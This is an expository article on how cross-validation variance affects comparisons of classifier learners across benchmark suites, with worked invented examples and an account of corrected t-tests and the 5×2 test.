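# Cross-validation variance and the comparison of classifier learners on benchmark suites

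## What a cross-validated comparison over many datasets measures

Researchers often compare methods for building classifiers by running each method on a collection of datasets and ranking the methods by average accuracy. They usually estimate accuracy on each dataset by cross-validation, which trains and tests a method several times on different parts of the same data. The estimate varies with which examples happened to be in the dataset and how the researcher divided them. On datasets of a few hundred examples, this variation can exceed the differences in accuracy between methods, so the ranking might change if someone collected the data again.

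A classifier is a function that assigns an example, such as a table row describing one patient, to one of a fixed set of classes. A learner is the training procedure that turns a set of examples with known classes into a classifier. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, count any search for good settings as part of the learner, provided that the search uses only training data. By this definition, a random forest with default settings and one with searched settings are two learners. The leaderboard of TabArena, a collection of tabular datasets, has separate entries for default and tuned versions of a model. In November 2026 it had 109 entries for 59 models, according to *Seldon TFM family* (2026).

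### Cross-validation on one dataset

A classifier tends to do better on the examples it was trained on than on new ones. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (Arlot and Celisse, 2009) traces this problem back to work from the early 1930s. The simplest remedy is to split the dataset once into training and test examples. But if the dataset has only 150 examples, a test set of 30 gives a score in steps of 3.3 percentage points, and those 30 examples contribute nothing to training.

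K-fold cross-validation uses every example for both training and testing. The researcher shuffles the data and splits it into K disjoint parts of equal size, called folds. With 150 examples and K = 10, each fold holds 15. In each of ten rounds, the learner trains on 135 examples, and the resulting classifier predicts the classes of the 15 in the remaining fold. Each fold is used for testing once, so every example gets one prediction, from a classifier that did not train on it. If a₁ to a₁₀ are the shares of correct predictions in the ten folds, the cross-validated accuracy is (a₁ + … + a₁₀) / 10. When the folds are equal in size, this is also the share correct overall, so 126 correct predictions out of 150 give 0.840. A user would normally deploy a classifier trained on all 150 examples, not one of these ten.

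In stratified cross-validation, each fold has roughly the same class proportions as the whole dataset. OpenML, an online platform for sharing datasets and experiments, describes this as the typical choice for classification. *A Study of Cross-Validation and Bootstrap for Accuracy Estimation and Model Selection* (Kohavi, 1995) helped make ten folds a common default. It reported more than half a million runs of two learners and found that ten folds may select classifiers better than leave-one-out, which makes each example its own fold and takes more computation. Repeated cross-validation runs the whole procedure several times, reshuffling the data into new folds each time, and averages the results.

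### From many datasets to one table

A benchmark suite is a fixed collection of datasets on which researchers compare learners under one protocol. *OpenML Benchmarking Suites and the OpenML100* (Bischl, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2017) selects 100 classification datasets with 500 to 100,000 examples each and excludes, among others, those with very rare classes. Each dataset comes with a target column and predefined splits, so that different learners are trained and tested on the same examples in every fold.

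The raw output of a cross-validated comparison over many datasets is one score for each combination of learner, dataset and fold. In *OpenML: An R Package to Connect to the Machine Learning Platform OpenML*, for instance, Casalicchio, Bossek and colleagues (2017) ran six learners with ten-fold cross-validation on datasets of 100 to 999 examples. They drew a box plot of the ten fold scores for each learner on each dataset. Another plot shows only the mean of each set of ten scores.

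For the larger *TabArena* benchmark, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets, kept 51 (38 of them for classification) and ran 16 models. They used three-fold cross-validation, repeated ten times on datasets of fewer than 2,500 examples and three times on the rest, because randomness matters less as datasets grow. According to *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026), the organisers fixed all splits before any model ran. *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) gives a total of 816 scores per learner, with 30 on each of the 17 smaller datasets and 9 on each of the 34 larger ones.

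Of the thirteen previous benchmarks that Erickson and colleagues tabulate, five scored every dataset on a single split, in one case across 300 datasets. With only one split per dataset, a reader cannot tell from the results how much a different split would have changed them.

To rank the learners, the researcher first averages the scores over folds, which gives one mean for each learner on each dataset. The researcher then combines these means across datasets, using a plain mean or one of several ranking schemes, to get one number per learner.

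### An invented example

The figures below are invented. Three learners, A, B and C, have cross-validated accuracies on four datasets, D1 to D4.

| Dataset | Examples | A | B | C | A minus B, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 150 | 0.840 | 0.813 | 0.800 | +2.7 |
| D2 | 300 | 0.780 | 0.760 | 0.750 | +2.0 |
| D3 | 1,000 | 0.870 | 0.875 | 0.850 | −0.5 |
| D4 | 5,000 | 0.912 | 0.915 | 0.900 | −0.3 |
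| Mean | | 0.8505 | 0.8408 | 0.8250 | +1.0 |

A leads B by about one percentage point on the mean, and a paper with this table would probably report A as the winner. On D1, A has 126 of 150 examples right and B has 122. If A had missed three more and B had got three more right, A would have 123 correct (0.820) and B 125 (0.833). The means would then be 0.8455 for A and 0.8458 for B, so changing six predictions in a study with 6,450 examples would reverse the ranking.

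D1 has this power because the plain mean gives each dataset the same weight. One prediction on D1 moves a learner's mean by 1/600, while one on D4 moves it by 1/20,000, so undoing A's lead on D4 alone would take 194 changed predictions. (Pooling all the examples would put B ahead from the start, with 5,800 correct to A's 5,790.)

For a classifier that gets 84% of the population right, the number correct among 150 fresh examples has a standard deviation of about 4.5, so a change of three is ordinary. Shifts in opposite directions for A and B are less common, because learners tested on the same examples tend to get the same ones wrong, which makes their scores move together to some extent.

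### How common small datasets are

Datasets of this size are widely used. Eve and colleagues found that more than half of the most used fifth of datasets on OpenML in November 2026 had fewer than 1,000 examples. They also report that half of the 36 datasets in the tabular benchmark TabZilla have between 148 and 2,550 examples, and that a quarter of the 111 datasets in a 2025 tabular benchmark by Shmuel and colleagues have between 43 and 674.

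Curators of recent suites have raised the minimum dataset size. TabArena requires at least 500 training examples, which would exclude D1 and D2, and its median dataset has 6,497 rows. Even so, 29 of its 51 datasets have fewer than 10,000 rows, as do 80 of the 142 in the newer suite BeyondArena, by the count in *TabAbax* (2026). TabArena's smallest dataset has 748 rows, so a gap of half a percentage point between two learners on it amounts to about four examples.

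### Which classifier is better, and which learner

"A is better than B" can be a claim about two trained classifiers or about the two learners that produced them. *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) illustrates the difference with two products. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells trains a classifier once and builds it into the instrument, so it wants the most accurate classifier it can get. A company that sells an email program with a junk filter ships a learner that retrains on each customer's mail, so it wants the learner that does best across many training sets it will never see.

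Dietterich identifies nine statistical questions in the field. Eight concern a single domain, and which of these applies depends on whether there is enough data for a separate test set.

| Question within one domain | Large sample | Small sample |
|---|---|---|
| How accurate is this classifier? | 1 | 2 |
| Which of two classifiers is more accurate? | 3 | 4 |
| How accurate are the classifiers this learner produces? | 5 | 6 |
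| Which of two learners produces more accurate classifiers? | 7 | 8 |

Question 9 is which of two learners will do better on new domains, given datasets from several domains. Dietterich thought it perhaps the most fundamental and difficult question in machine learning. Comparing A with B on D1 falls under Question 8, but declaring A the winner over all four datasets answers Question 9. Dietterich objected that researchers applied simple tests to lists of cross-validated scores without allowing for the uncertainty of each comparison. In the invented table, such a test would treat A's lead on D1 as certain, although it rests on four examples.

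Papers often conflate the two kinds of claim. Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, describe the typical case. A paper states that logistic regression performs well on a problem, which is a claim about a learner, but supports it by testing one fitted model on held-out data. A researcher who proposes a new method needs the claim about the learner, because the aim is to show that the method will work on other data too. That claim is also much harder to establish. Luo and Barber prove that no test that only runs the learner and observes the results can reveal much about its average performance at a given training size, unless the available data are many times larger than that size. A dataset like D1 falls far short of this, since it supplies one real sample of 150, and the ten training sets of a ten-fold run are overlapping subsets of that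 sample.

Cross-validation is at least meant to evaluate the learner. For linear regression fitted by least squares, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) proved in *Cross-validation* that the cross-validated error estimates the average error over many possible training sets more closely than it estimates the error of the model fitted to the data at hand. Their proof covers only that case. A practitioner about to deploy one model would rather know that model's error, and cross-validation is a weaker guide to it than its popularity suggests.

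A fair comparison of learners has to allow for everything that could make one look better by luck. Dietterich lists four sources of such luck: the choice of test examples, the choice of training examples, randomness inside the learner (such as the starting weights of a neural network) and wrong labels in the test data. Eve and colleagues distinguish two sources. Evaluation noise comes from testing on a finite number of examples, and training instability comes from differences in how good the learner's classifiers are across training sets or random seeds.

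### Four quantities called variance

Papers use "variance" or "standard deviation" for at least four quantities that one can compute or imagine from the same block of scores.

One is the spread across learners on a single dataset. On D1 the three learners' mean accuracies are 0.840, 0.813 and 0.800. A benchmark needs some spread, because a dataset cannot be used to rank learners that all score the same on it. But noise also adds to the spread, so three learners with the same true accuracy would usually still get three different scores.

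Another is the spread across datasets. A's scores run from 0.780 to 0.912, mostly because some datasets are harder than others, and B's follow the same pattern. The relevant quantity for a comparison is the across-dataset variation, which is how much the true difference between two learners changes from one dataset to another. The last column of the invented table gives a noisy view of it. A leads on the two small datasets and trails on the two large ones. This may be because A performs better with scarce data, or it may be luck on 450 examples. More folds would help distinguish these explanations only up to a point, and they would not reduce any real across-dataset variation.

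Fold variance is the sample variance of one learner's accuracy over the folds of one dataset. It is almost bound to be large on D1, because a fold has only 15 examples, so 13 correct gives an accuracy of 0.867 and 11 correct gives 0.733. Its square root often appears after a "±" next to a mean accuracy, and readers easily mistake it for a margin of error. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, warn against that reading because fold scores come from overlapping training data and are correlated.

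The margin of error that readers have in mind depends on the variance of the cross-validated mean, which is how much A's 0.840 would vary if someone drew a new dataset of 150 examples from the same source and split it afresh. Dividing the fold variance by ten does not give this variance, because any two training sets in a ten-fold run on D1 share 120 of their 135 examples, and each example affects the result both when it is tested and when it helps train the classifiers that predict the others. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) separates the variance into a part due to sampling the data and a part due to randomly assigning examples to folds. Repeating the cross-validation on the same data averages out only the part due to random assignment.

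Vanwinckelen and Blockeel (2012), in *On Estimating Model Accuracy with Repeated Cross-Validation*, show how misleading the narrow intervals from repeated cross-validation can be. They treated nine large datasets as complete populations, drew samples of 200 or 1,000 examples from each, and cross-validated two learners on the samples. On 200 examples from the "adult" dataset, one ten-fold run of the decision-tree learner C4.5 gave an accuracy of 72.0%, with a 95% interval from 65.8% to 78.2%. Thirty repetitions gave 72.1%, with an interval from 71.0% to 73.3%. The tree trained on all 200 examples correctly classified 76.1% of the remaining population. Part of the shortfall may come from training on 180 examples instead of 200 during cross-validation. The rest comes from the particular sample, so reshuffling the same 200 examples could not reveal it. Across the whole experiment, most single-run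 intervals contained the trained model's true accuracy, but most repeated-run intervals did not.

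## Estimating how variable a cross-validated accuracy is

If a classifier gets each new example right with probability p, independently of the others, its accuracy on n examples has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). This binomial formula gives a quick estimate of how far a measured accuracy may lie from the true one. Since p is unknown, researchers substitute the measured accuracy. For learner A on the invented dataset D1, the estimate is √(0.84 × 0.16 / 150), or about 0.030.

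| Dataset | Examples | Accuracy of A | Binomial standard deviation | Gap between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 150 | 0.840 | 0.030 | 0.027 |
| D2 | 300 | 0.780 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| D3 | 1,000 | 0.870 | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| D4 | 5,000 | 0.912 | 0.004 | 0.003 |

On every dataset, the gap between A and B is smaller than the standard deviation of A's accuracy. The gap has its own standard deviation, which depends on how often A and B misclassify the same examples. The standard deviation of A's accuracy is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so reducing it to one percentage point on D1 would take about 1,340 examples.

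Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked the binomial formula on three classification tasks with neural networks. They repeatedly drew a training set with replacement (bootstrapping) and tested on the examples left out. The spread of the scores roughly matched the formula's prediction. They concluded that the limited size of the test set explains most of the variance from sampling the data.

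The formula describes one fixed classifier, but cross-validation tests more than one. Ten classifiers predict the examples of D1, and a new sample of 150 examples would produce ten others, which might all be slightly better or slightly worse.

### Evaluation noise and training instability

For a single split, the two sources of variance separate exactly. Let g be the classifier that the learner produces from the training part, and let R(g) be its true accuracy on the whole population. Then

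variance of the test score = average variance of the score for a given g + variance of R(g).

The variance for a given g, averaged over g, is the evaluation noise, and the variance of R(g) is the training instability. A larger test set reduces only the evaluation noise.

Suppose that classifiers trained on 135 examples have true accuracies with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. (This number is invented too.) On one fold of 15 examples, evaluation noise has a standard deviation of about 9.5 points and the total is about 9.7, so the instability adds very little. The ten folds together hold 150 test examples, which reduces evaluation noise to 3 points. But the ten training sets share most of their examples, so the ten true accuracies tend to be high or low together. If they were perfectly correlated with each other and independent of the evaluation noise, the 2 points would not average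 out and the total would be about 3.6.

In 2021, many deep-learning papers accounted for variance only by retraining with several random initial weights. Bouthillier and colleagues showed that this missed the largest source, the sampling of the data. On five tasks covering images, text and peptide binding, they varied one source of randomness at a time, 200 times each, and held the others fixed. Bootstrapping the data generally caused more than twice as much variance as changing the initial weights. Changing the order of the training examples caused about as much as changing the initial weights. They also reran the hyperparameter search 20 times with each of three search methods, and on average this too caused about as much variance as the initial weights. These contributions interact, so they do not add up to the total. A bootstrap sample changes the test examples as well as the training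 examples, so the variance attributed to the data includes both evaluation noise and training instability.

### The variance of an average of correlated splits

Let σ² be the variance of the score on one split, and let τ be the covariance between the scores on any two splits. The variance of the mean of K scores is 1/K² times the sum of K variances and K(K − 1) covariances, so

variance of the cross-validated mean = σ²/K + (K − 1)τ/K.

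In terms of the fold correlation ρ = τ/σ², this variance is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K). If the scores were independent, τ would be zero and the variance would fall as 1/K. When the scores are positively correlated, the variance approaches τ as K grows, and further splits of the same data cannot reduce it below τ.

The floor exists because all the splits reuse one sample. Even endless random splits of D1 only divide the same 150 examples in different ways. If those examples happen to be easier than most, or train unusually good classifiers, that raises the estimated accuracy across all the splits. O'Connell and Speiser call this remaining variance the sampling variance.

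The floor depends on ρ. Eve and colleagues quote an approximation by Nadeau and Bengio (2003), who set ρ equal to the share of the data in each test set. This is correct if the choice of training set does not affect which examples the classifier gets wrong. For random splits of D1 into 135 training and 15 test examples, ρ would be 0.1. The standard deviation of A's mean accuracy would then be 9.5 points after one split, 4.1 after ten and 3.1 after a hundred, with a floor of 3.0. The floor equals the binomial value for 150 examples because, in this idealised case, splitting can at best test every example equally often.

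A single ten-fold run would reach 3.0 points. Its folds do not overlap, so in the idealised case their scores are uncorrelated and the variance of their mean is σ²/10. Ten independent random splits need the same number of fits, but they would leave about 35% of the examples untested and test others several times, so their mean would have 1.9 times the variance.

### Why one run cannot show its own variance

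A researcher with one dataset can compute the sample variance of the K scores, called the fold variance. Half the squared difference between two scores has expectation σ² − τ, because whatever the two scores share cancels in the subtraction. The fold variance is the average of these terms over all pairs, so its expectation is also σ² − τ, or σ²(1 − ρ). Dividing the fold variance by K therefore underestimates the true variance of the mean by τ, the floor, on average.

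For example, suppose that on ten random splits one learner has σ² = 0.010 and τ = 0.001, and another has σ² = 0.012 and τ = 0.003. Both have an expected fold variance of 0.009, so dividing by ten and taking the square root gives an estimated standard deviation of 3.0 points for each. The true standard deviations are 4.4 and 6.2 points.

One K-fold run gives n errors, one for each example. Bengio and Grandvalet proved in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* that no function of these errors has an expected value equal to the variance of their mean under every distribution of the data.

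The proof is short. By symmetry, the covariances among the n errors take only three values: v for the variance of a single error, ω for two errors in the same fold, and γ for two errors in different folds. With m examples per fold, the variance of the mean is

v/n + (m − 1)ω/n + (n − m)γ/n.

Assuming that the estimator has a Taylor expansion, Bengio and Grandvalet first show that an unbiased estimator would have to be built from products of pairs of errors. The expectation of any such estimator has the form a(v + μ²) + b(ω + μ²) + c(γ + μ²), where μ is the average error. To match the variance, a, b and c must equal 1/n, (m − 1)/n and (n − m)/n. These values sum to one, but a, b and c must sum to zero for μ² to drop out, so no such estimator is unbiased.

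Informally, a run produces one cross-validated mean, and a single draw is not enough to determine its variance. Reshuffling the same data does not give a second independent draw. The theorem also covers leave-one-out and the difference between two learners' scores, which matters for significance tests. It does not rule out an estimator that is unbiased under additional assumptions, or show that every estimator is badly wrong.

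Bengio and Grandvalet studied how wrong the naive estimate can be by simulating ten-fold cross-validation of linear regression with 30 features. With clean data, the covariance between folds contributed heavily to the variance in small samples but little in large ones. When they drew about 5% of the examples from a much wider distribution, the covariance contributed about as much as the variance of the individual errors, even with 20 examples per fitted parameter. Ignoring the covariance would have caused an error about as large as the variance itself.

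One option is to assume that ρ equals the test share t, which makes the variance of the mean equal to the fold variance times (1/K + t/(1 − t)). For ten splits with a tenth of the data in each test set, the factor is 0.211 instead of 0.1. In the example above, this gives 4.4 points for both learners, which is correct for the one with ρ = 0.1 but too low for the other, whose true value is 6.2. O'Connell and Speiser show that the correction is exact to first order only under a particular relation between the effects of training and testing, and can otherwise err in either direction. Nadeau and Bengio derived it for random splits, and for a single K-fold run in the idealised case it gives about twice the true variance.

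A researcher with enough data doesn't need such an assumption. They can draw many separate small datasets from a large one, cross-validate on each, and measure how much the mean accuracies vary. This method is useful for studying cross-validation, but someone who has only the 150 examples of D1 can't use it.

### How many folds

O'Connell and Speiser derived an exact formula for the variance from the effect each example has when it is tested and the effect it has through training. Let V be the variance across examples of the testing effect, T the variance of the training effect, and C the covariance of the two. To a first approximation, the variance of the K-fold mean is

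(V + T + 2C)/n.

A mislabelled example, for instance, usually counts as an error when tested and may also harm the classifiers it helps train, which increases C.

The binomial formula roughly gives V/n and omits T + 2C. Because T + 2C can be negative, the true variance can be smaller than the binomial value. In a simulation by O'Connell and Speiser, T + 2C made up 45% of the first-order variance of the Brier score (the mean squared error of predicted probabilities). If the same share applied to A's accuracy on D1, the standard deviation would be about 4.0 points instead of 3.0.

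The number of folds, K, does not appear in the first-order formula for the variance, and at first order it matters only through the size of the training sets. Many textbooks and papers warn that more folds increase the variance because the training sets overlap more, a warning that O'Connell and Speiser find generally unjustified. More overlap does raise the covariance between some errors, but every example has the same total weight in training whatever K is, and the covariances add up to the same amount.

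Smaller effects do depend on K. Randomly assigning examples to folds adds some split noise, which leave-one-out avoids because it has only one possible set of folds. If sampling variance does not rise with training set size, leave-one-out has the lowest variance of any K-fold design. If a further condition on how pairs of examples interact also holds, a fixed number of fits gives the lowest variance as one run with many folds, rather than as repeated runs with fewer folds. Under these conditions, the 30 fits that TabArena runs on each small dataset would give a more stable accuracy as one 30-fold run than as ten repeats of three-fold cross-validation.

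To test the theory, O'Connell and Speiser simulated 100,000 datasets at each of three sizes, 250, 500 and 1,000 examples. They compared two, five and ten folds, leave-one-out and random splits, using one learner, a smoother that predicts from a weighted average of nearby examples. The measured variances were between 0.992 and 1.060 times those the theory predicted. Without its second-order terms, the theory was off by up to 23%. With 250 examples, the variance of both the squared error and the Brier score fell steadily from two folds to five, ten and leave-one-out.

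These results strongly support the formula, but only for one smooth learner, and none of the simulations measured accuracy. The first-order approximation works when the joint effects of several training examples are small. These effects can be large when a prediction depends on only a few training examples, as it may in a deep decision tree, and K may then matter more.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC), another common score, responds differently to the number of folds. AUC measures how often a classifier ranks a positive example above a negative one. Ordinary K-fold cross-validation compares only pairs in the same fold, so using more folds leaves fewer pairs to compare. In the simulations, five folds gave a lower variance than ten at every sample size.

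When estimating accuracy on a small dataset, training-set size and computing time are better reasons for choosing K than concern about variance. On D1, two-fold cross-validation trains on 75 examples, so it evaluates a noticeably worse classifier than one trained on all 150. Ten-fold trains on 135 examples, and leave-one-out trains on 149 but requires 150 fits.

### How many repeats, and the sample gain

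Repeating cross-validation reduces only the noise from how the data are split. According to O'Connell and Speiser's theory, this noise is already small for K-fold, so repeats should help little. Eve and colleagues view repeats more favourably and recommend splitting the data repeatedly.

They simulated a researcher with little data. They drew many small study sets from a large pool and split each one at random, usually up to 20 times, holding out 20% of the examples for testing. They also set aside a very large benchmarking set, of 100,000 to 600,000 examples in the main experiments, and used it to measure every trained model's true score almost exactly. Subtracting this true score from the test score leaves only the error due to the small test set.

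The sample gain from averaging over K splits is the factor by which the test set of a single split would have to grow to give equally low evaluation noise. With a gain of 5, the average has the same evaluation noise as one split with five times as many test examples.

The simulated task was a noise-free linear regression with five features and 1,000 training examples, redrawn 1,000 times. The real data were Yelp reviews (1,000 training examples) and images of lymph-node tissue (400), with 50 study sets each.

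| Learner | Task | 5 splits | 20 splits | 200 splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | Simulated | 2.7 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| ExtraTrees (200 randomised trees) | Simulated | 3.0 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Small neural network | Simulated | 3.3 | 6.8 | 9.9 |
| Random features | Simulated | 3.6 | 8.6 | 14.8 |
| DenseNet121 | Tissue images | 4.7 | 7.8 | – |
| WideResNet101 | Tissue images | 5.3 | 11.1 | – |
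| BERT | Yelp reviews | 3.7 | 7.4 | – |
| XLM-RoBERTa | Yelp reviews | 3.6 | 11.1 | – |

The values for real data are rough. Both gains of 11.1 have a 95% interval of 7.9 to 16.7. Eve and colleagues found that, with 50 study sets, such intervals cover the true value only about 90% of the time.

The gain for ridge regression levels off near 5, which corresponds to testing on the whole study set, since each test set holds a fifth of the data. Ridge regressions fitted on different splits make nearly the same errors on the same examples, so averaging over more splits adds almost nothing beyond that point. The random-features learner fits a ridge regression to 50 nonlinear features that it redraws at every fit, so two fits often make errors on different examples. Averaging over many fits smooths out these differences, so the gain can exceed 5 without any new data.

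Much of the advantage of using more than five splits arises because the splits are random and leave some examples untested at first. A further experiment compared random splits with ordinary K-fold for three image networks, using 240 training examples from the tissue images. One five-fold run had gains between 3.9 and 6.3, and four repeats raised them to between 6.6 and 8.5. Five random splits had gains between 3.2 and 4.4, and 20 had gains between 6.8 and 10.2. Repeats should therefore help a benchmark that already uses complete K-fold runs less than the table suggests. Each network fit also used a new random seed, whereas O'Connell and Speiser hold seeds fixed or average them out, which explains some of the remaining difference between the two papers.

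A more serious limit is that the sample gain covers only evaluation noise, because subtracting each model's true score removes training instability. Eve and colleagues report that the covariance between splits is typically 10 to 1,000 times larger before the subtraction than after it, though part of this difference probably comes from their simulations, in which every redraw also changed the regression problem. The floor τ may be much higher for the raw scores, so a sample gain of 10 does not mean that the variance of the cross-validated mean falls to a tenth.

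Using multiple splits helped reveal unstable training. On the Yelp reviews with 3,000 training examples, BERT had a slightly higher mean accuracy than XLM-RoBERTa, which sometimes failed to learn. These failures usually didn't appear in a single split, so XLM-RoBERTa ranked first in roughly 70% to 85% of single-split runs. When accuracy was averaged over 20 splits, BERT ranked first in 56% of runs, up from 24% with one split but still close to chance.

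### When to stop splitting

Eve and colleagues also propose a way to decide after three splits whether more are worth the computing time. For each pair of splits, they compute the correlation between the two models' errors on the examples that both splits held out. The redundancy ω is the average of these correlations multiplied by the test share. The sample gain after K splits is then roughly K/(1 + (K − 1)ω).

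If two models always make the same errors and the test share is 0.2, ω is 0.2. The formula then gives a gain of 4.2 after 20 splits and 4.9 after 200. These values are very close to those measured for ridge regression. A measured gain near the formula's maximum is a reason to stop adding splits.

They tested the rule on 243 simulated configurations fixed in advance, with 50 runs each. Among the third of runs with the highest redundancy after three splits, none belonged to a configuration with a gain of 10 or more at 20 splits. Low redundancy was less informative, since only 34% of the runs in the lowest third reached a gain of 7. On 36 configurations of the tissue-image task, redundancy and gain had a rank correlation of −0.90.

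The rule is hard to apply to a very small table. Two random test sets of 30 examples from D1 share six examples on average, so three splits provide about 18 comparisons. Test sets within one K-fold run share no examples, so a researcher would need at least two repeats. The rule also requires a score that averages over individual examples, such as accuracy, so it does not apply to the AUC.

None of these experiments used small classification tables. The closest is the simulated regression with 100 training examples, where 20 splits gave gains of 4.0 to 10.5. With five training examples, the gains were 2.2 to 2.9. Going from five to 20 splits still helped every learner at these sizes, by a factor of 1.1 to 2.0.

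### Stratification, seeds and tuning

Stratification takes almost no extra effort and guards against folds with unusual class proportions. If a class has 12 of the 150 examples in D1, a random fold of 15 has about a 27% chance of containing none of them. The benefit may be negligible when the classes are balanced. Eve and colleagues found almost no change in variance for three image networks on the tissue data. The exception was a network that had learned little and often predicted the same class for every example, so its score depended on the fold's class proportions. Stratifying halved the variance of its accuracy on a single split.

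Changing only the random seed on a fixed split is a poor use of computing time. With 100 training examples, Eve and colleagues compared 20 fits on one split with 20 fits on different splits. The sample gain for the small neural network was 2.1 on the fixed split and 6.7 on different splits. For ridge regression, which has no internal randomness, the gains were 1.0 and 3.9. Changing the seed and the split together is better because averaging the fits then covers both sources of variation.

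Bouthillier and colleagues gave the same advice for a related reason. Anything that stays fixed across fits makes their scores more correlated, which limits how much averaging can reduce the variance. They tuned each network once, reused the settings, and averaged up to 100 fits. Varying only the initial weights was at best as precise as averaging two separately tuned fits. Varying everything except the tuning was as precise as averaging between two and 100 separately tuned fits, depending on the task, and took 21 hours instead of the 1,070 needed to tune every fit. They were estimating average performance over splits of the dataset at hand, so these figures exclude the variation that comes from which dataset was drawn.

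Reusing one set of tuned settings saves computation, but if the search used all 150 examples of D1, the test examples influenced the choice of settings and the score may be too high. The alternative is to repeat the search within each training part. Eve and colleagues did this with 12 candidate settings, scoring each by three-fold cross-validation on the training part and then refitting the best. A ten-fold run on D1 would take 370 fits this way.

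Tuning can make a learner less stable. In the simulation, a random search for the small neural network occasionally chose very bad settings, and 51 of 20,000 final fits had more than ten times the median error. The network's sample gain after 20 splits was 6.8 with fixed settings, 14.2 with a grid search, and about 16 with a random search, after correcting for a few bad fits that had distorted the first estimate of 31.5. ExtraTrees changed much less, with gains of 4.3, 3.8 and 5.2 in the same order, because the grid search chose nearly the same settings on every split.

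## Testing whether two learners differ on one dataset

On the invented dataset D1, learner A classifies 126 of the 150 examples correctly and learner B classifies 122. To judge whether this lead could be due to chance, a researcher usually computes a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the two learners were equally accurate on average. By convention, researchers call a difference significant if its p-value is below 0.05. When the learners are equally accurate, a significant result is a false positive, and a sound test should give one on at most 5% of such datasets.

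### Same splits, and the variance of the difference

Readers often compare two accuracies by checking whether their error bars overlap. Error bars leave out the errors that the two learners share, which reduce the variance of the gap:

variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B.

Suppose B had only 114 examples right. The binomial 95% intervals would overlap, at 78% to 90% for A and 69% to 83% for B. If B missed the 24 examples that A missed and 12 more, all 12 disagreements would favour A. For equally accurate learners, each disagreement is like a coin toss, and the chance that all 12 land the same way is 1 in 2,048. A and B might instead disagree on 40 examples, 26 in A's favour and 14 in B's. A split at least that uneven happens about 8% of the time. The intervals are the same in both cases, but only the first difference is significant at the 5% level.

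McNemar's test is based on counting disagreements in this way. Dietterich recommends it when a learner takes too much computation to train more than once. The test treats the two trained classifiers as fixed, so it does not measure how much the result would change with another training set.

The two learners' errors coincide as much as possible only when both use the same splits. With separate random splits, learner A might be tested on 15 easy examples and learner B on 15 hard ones. Complete cross-validation avoids this by testing both learners on every example, but if their folds differ, a mislabelled example could still be in A's training set and not in B's when they classify the same test example.

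Suppose that the ten folds of D1, shared by A and B, gave these differences, in examples that A classified correctly minus examples that B did:

+2, −1, +1, 0, +2, −1, 0, +2, −1, 0.

They add up to A's lead of four and imply at least ten disagreements, seven in A's favor and three in B's. If these were the only disagreements, the gap of 2.7 percentage points would have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, compared with 4.4 points if A and B made their errors independently.

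### The ordinary and the corrected t-test

Let J be the number of fold differences, D̄ their mean and S² their sample variance. The ordinary paired t-test computes

t = D̄ / √(S²/J)

and compares the result with a t-distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom. On D1, D̄ is 0.4 examples per fold and S² is 1.6, so t = 0.4/√0.16 = 1.0. The 5% threshold for ten differences is 2.26.

The test assumes that the differences are independent draws from a normal distribution. Because fold scores are correlated, S²/J tends to underestimate the variance of the mean, so t tends to be too large.

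Nadeau and Bengio's corrected t-test replaces 1/J with 1/J + n_test/n_train, where n_test and n_train are the numbers of test and training examples in one split:

t = D̄ / √(S² × (1/J + n_test/n_train)).

The correction assumes that the correlation between folds equals the share of the data used for testing. Using a correlation of 0.211 instead of 0.1 on D1 lowers t to 0.69.

The choice of test matters more when the researcher repeats the cross-validation. Suppose ten repeats give 100 differences with the same mean and variance as the first ten.

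| Fold differences | Test | t | 5% threshold | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 1.00 | 2.26 | 0.34 |
| 10 | Corrected | 0.69 | 2.26 | 0.51 |
| 100 | Ordinary | 3.16 | 1.98 | 0.002 |
| 100 | Corrected | 0.91 | 1.98 | 0.37 |

With the ordinary test, repeating the cross-validation makes A's lead highly significant without any new data. Five repeats would be enough to pass the threshold. The corrected t cannot exceed 0.95 on these numbers, however many repeats the researcher runs, because the term n_test/n_train does not shrink.

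After one ten-fold run, the corrected test also gives a 95% interval for A's lead of 2.7 points plus or minus 8.8. With the same fold variance, A would need to lead by 14 examples instead of four for the difference to be significant.

### The 5×2 test

Dietterich proposed a test that reduces the overlap instead of correcting for it. The researcher splits the data into two halves, trains both learners on each half and tests them on the other, and repeats this with five random splits. Repeat r gives two differences, D_r1 and D_r2, and a variance estimate s_r² = (D_r1 − D_r2)²/2. The statistic is

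t = D_11 / √((s_1² + … + s_5²)/5),

with five degrees of freedom and a 5% threshold of 2.57.

The numerator of Dietterich's 5×2 cross-validated t-test is the difference between the two learners' error rates on a single fold, the first of the ten. In early experiments, Dietterich found that the mean difference over all folds was occasionally very far from the true difference, which produced large t values. Using one fold avoids this, but it discards most of the information about which learner is better and makes the result depend on which fold comes first. A later version by Alpaydin, the 5×2 F-test, uses all ten differences.

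The derivation assumes that the two differences in a repeat are independent, that the five variance estimates are independent of each other, and that the numerator is independent of the denominator. Dietterich acknowledged that the first two assumptions are false and that the third was unproven. For example, if a small cluster of one class falls entirely into one half, a nearest-neighbour classifier does badly on both folds. Dietterich settled on five repeats by experiment, because fewer made the variance estimate noisy and more made the dependence worse.

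On D1, each classifier would train on 75 examples and be tested on 75. If the variance of the difference grew in proportion to the number of test examples, A would need to classify eight more test examples correctly than the other classifier on the first fold, a lead of nearly 11 percentage points, for the difference to be significant.

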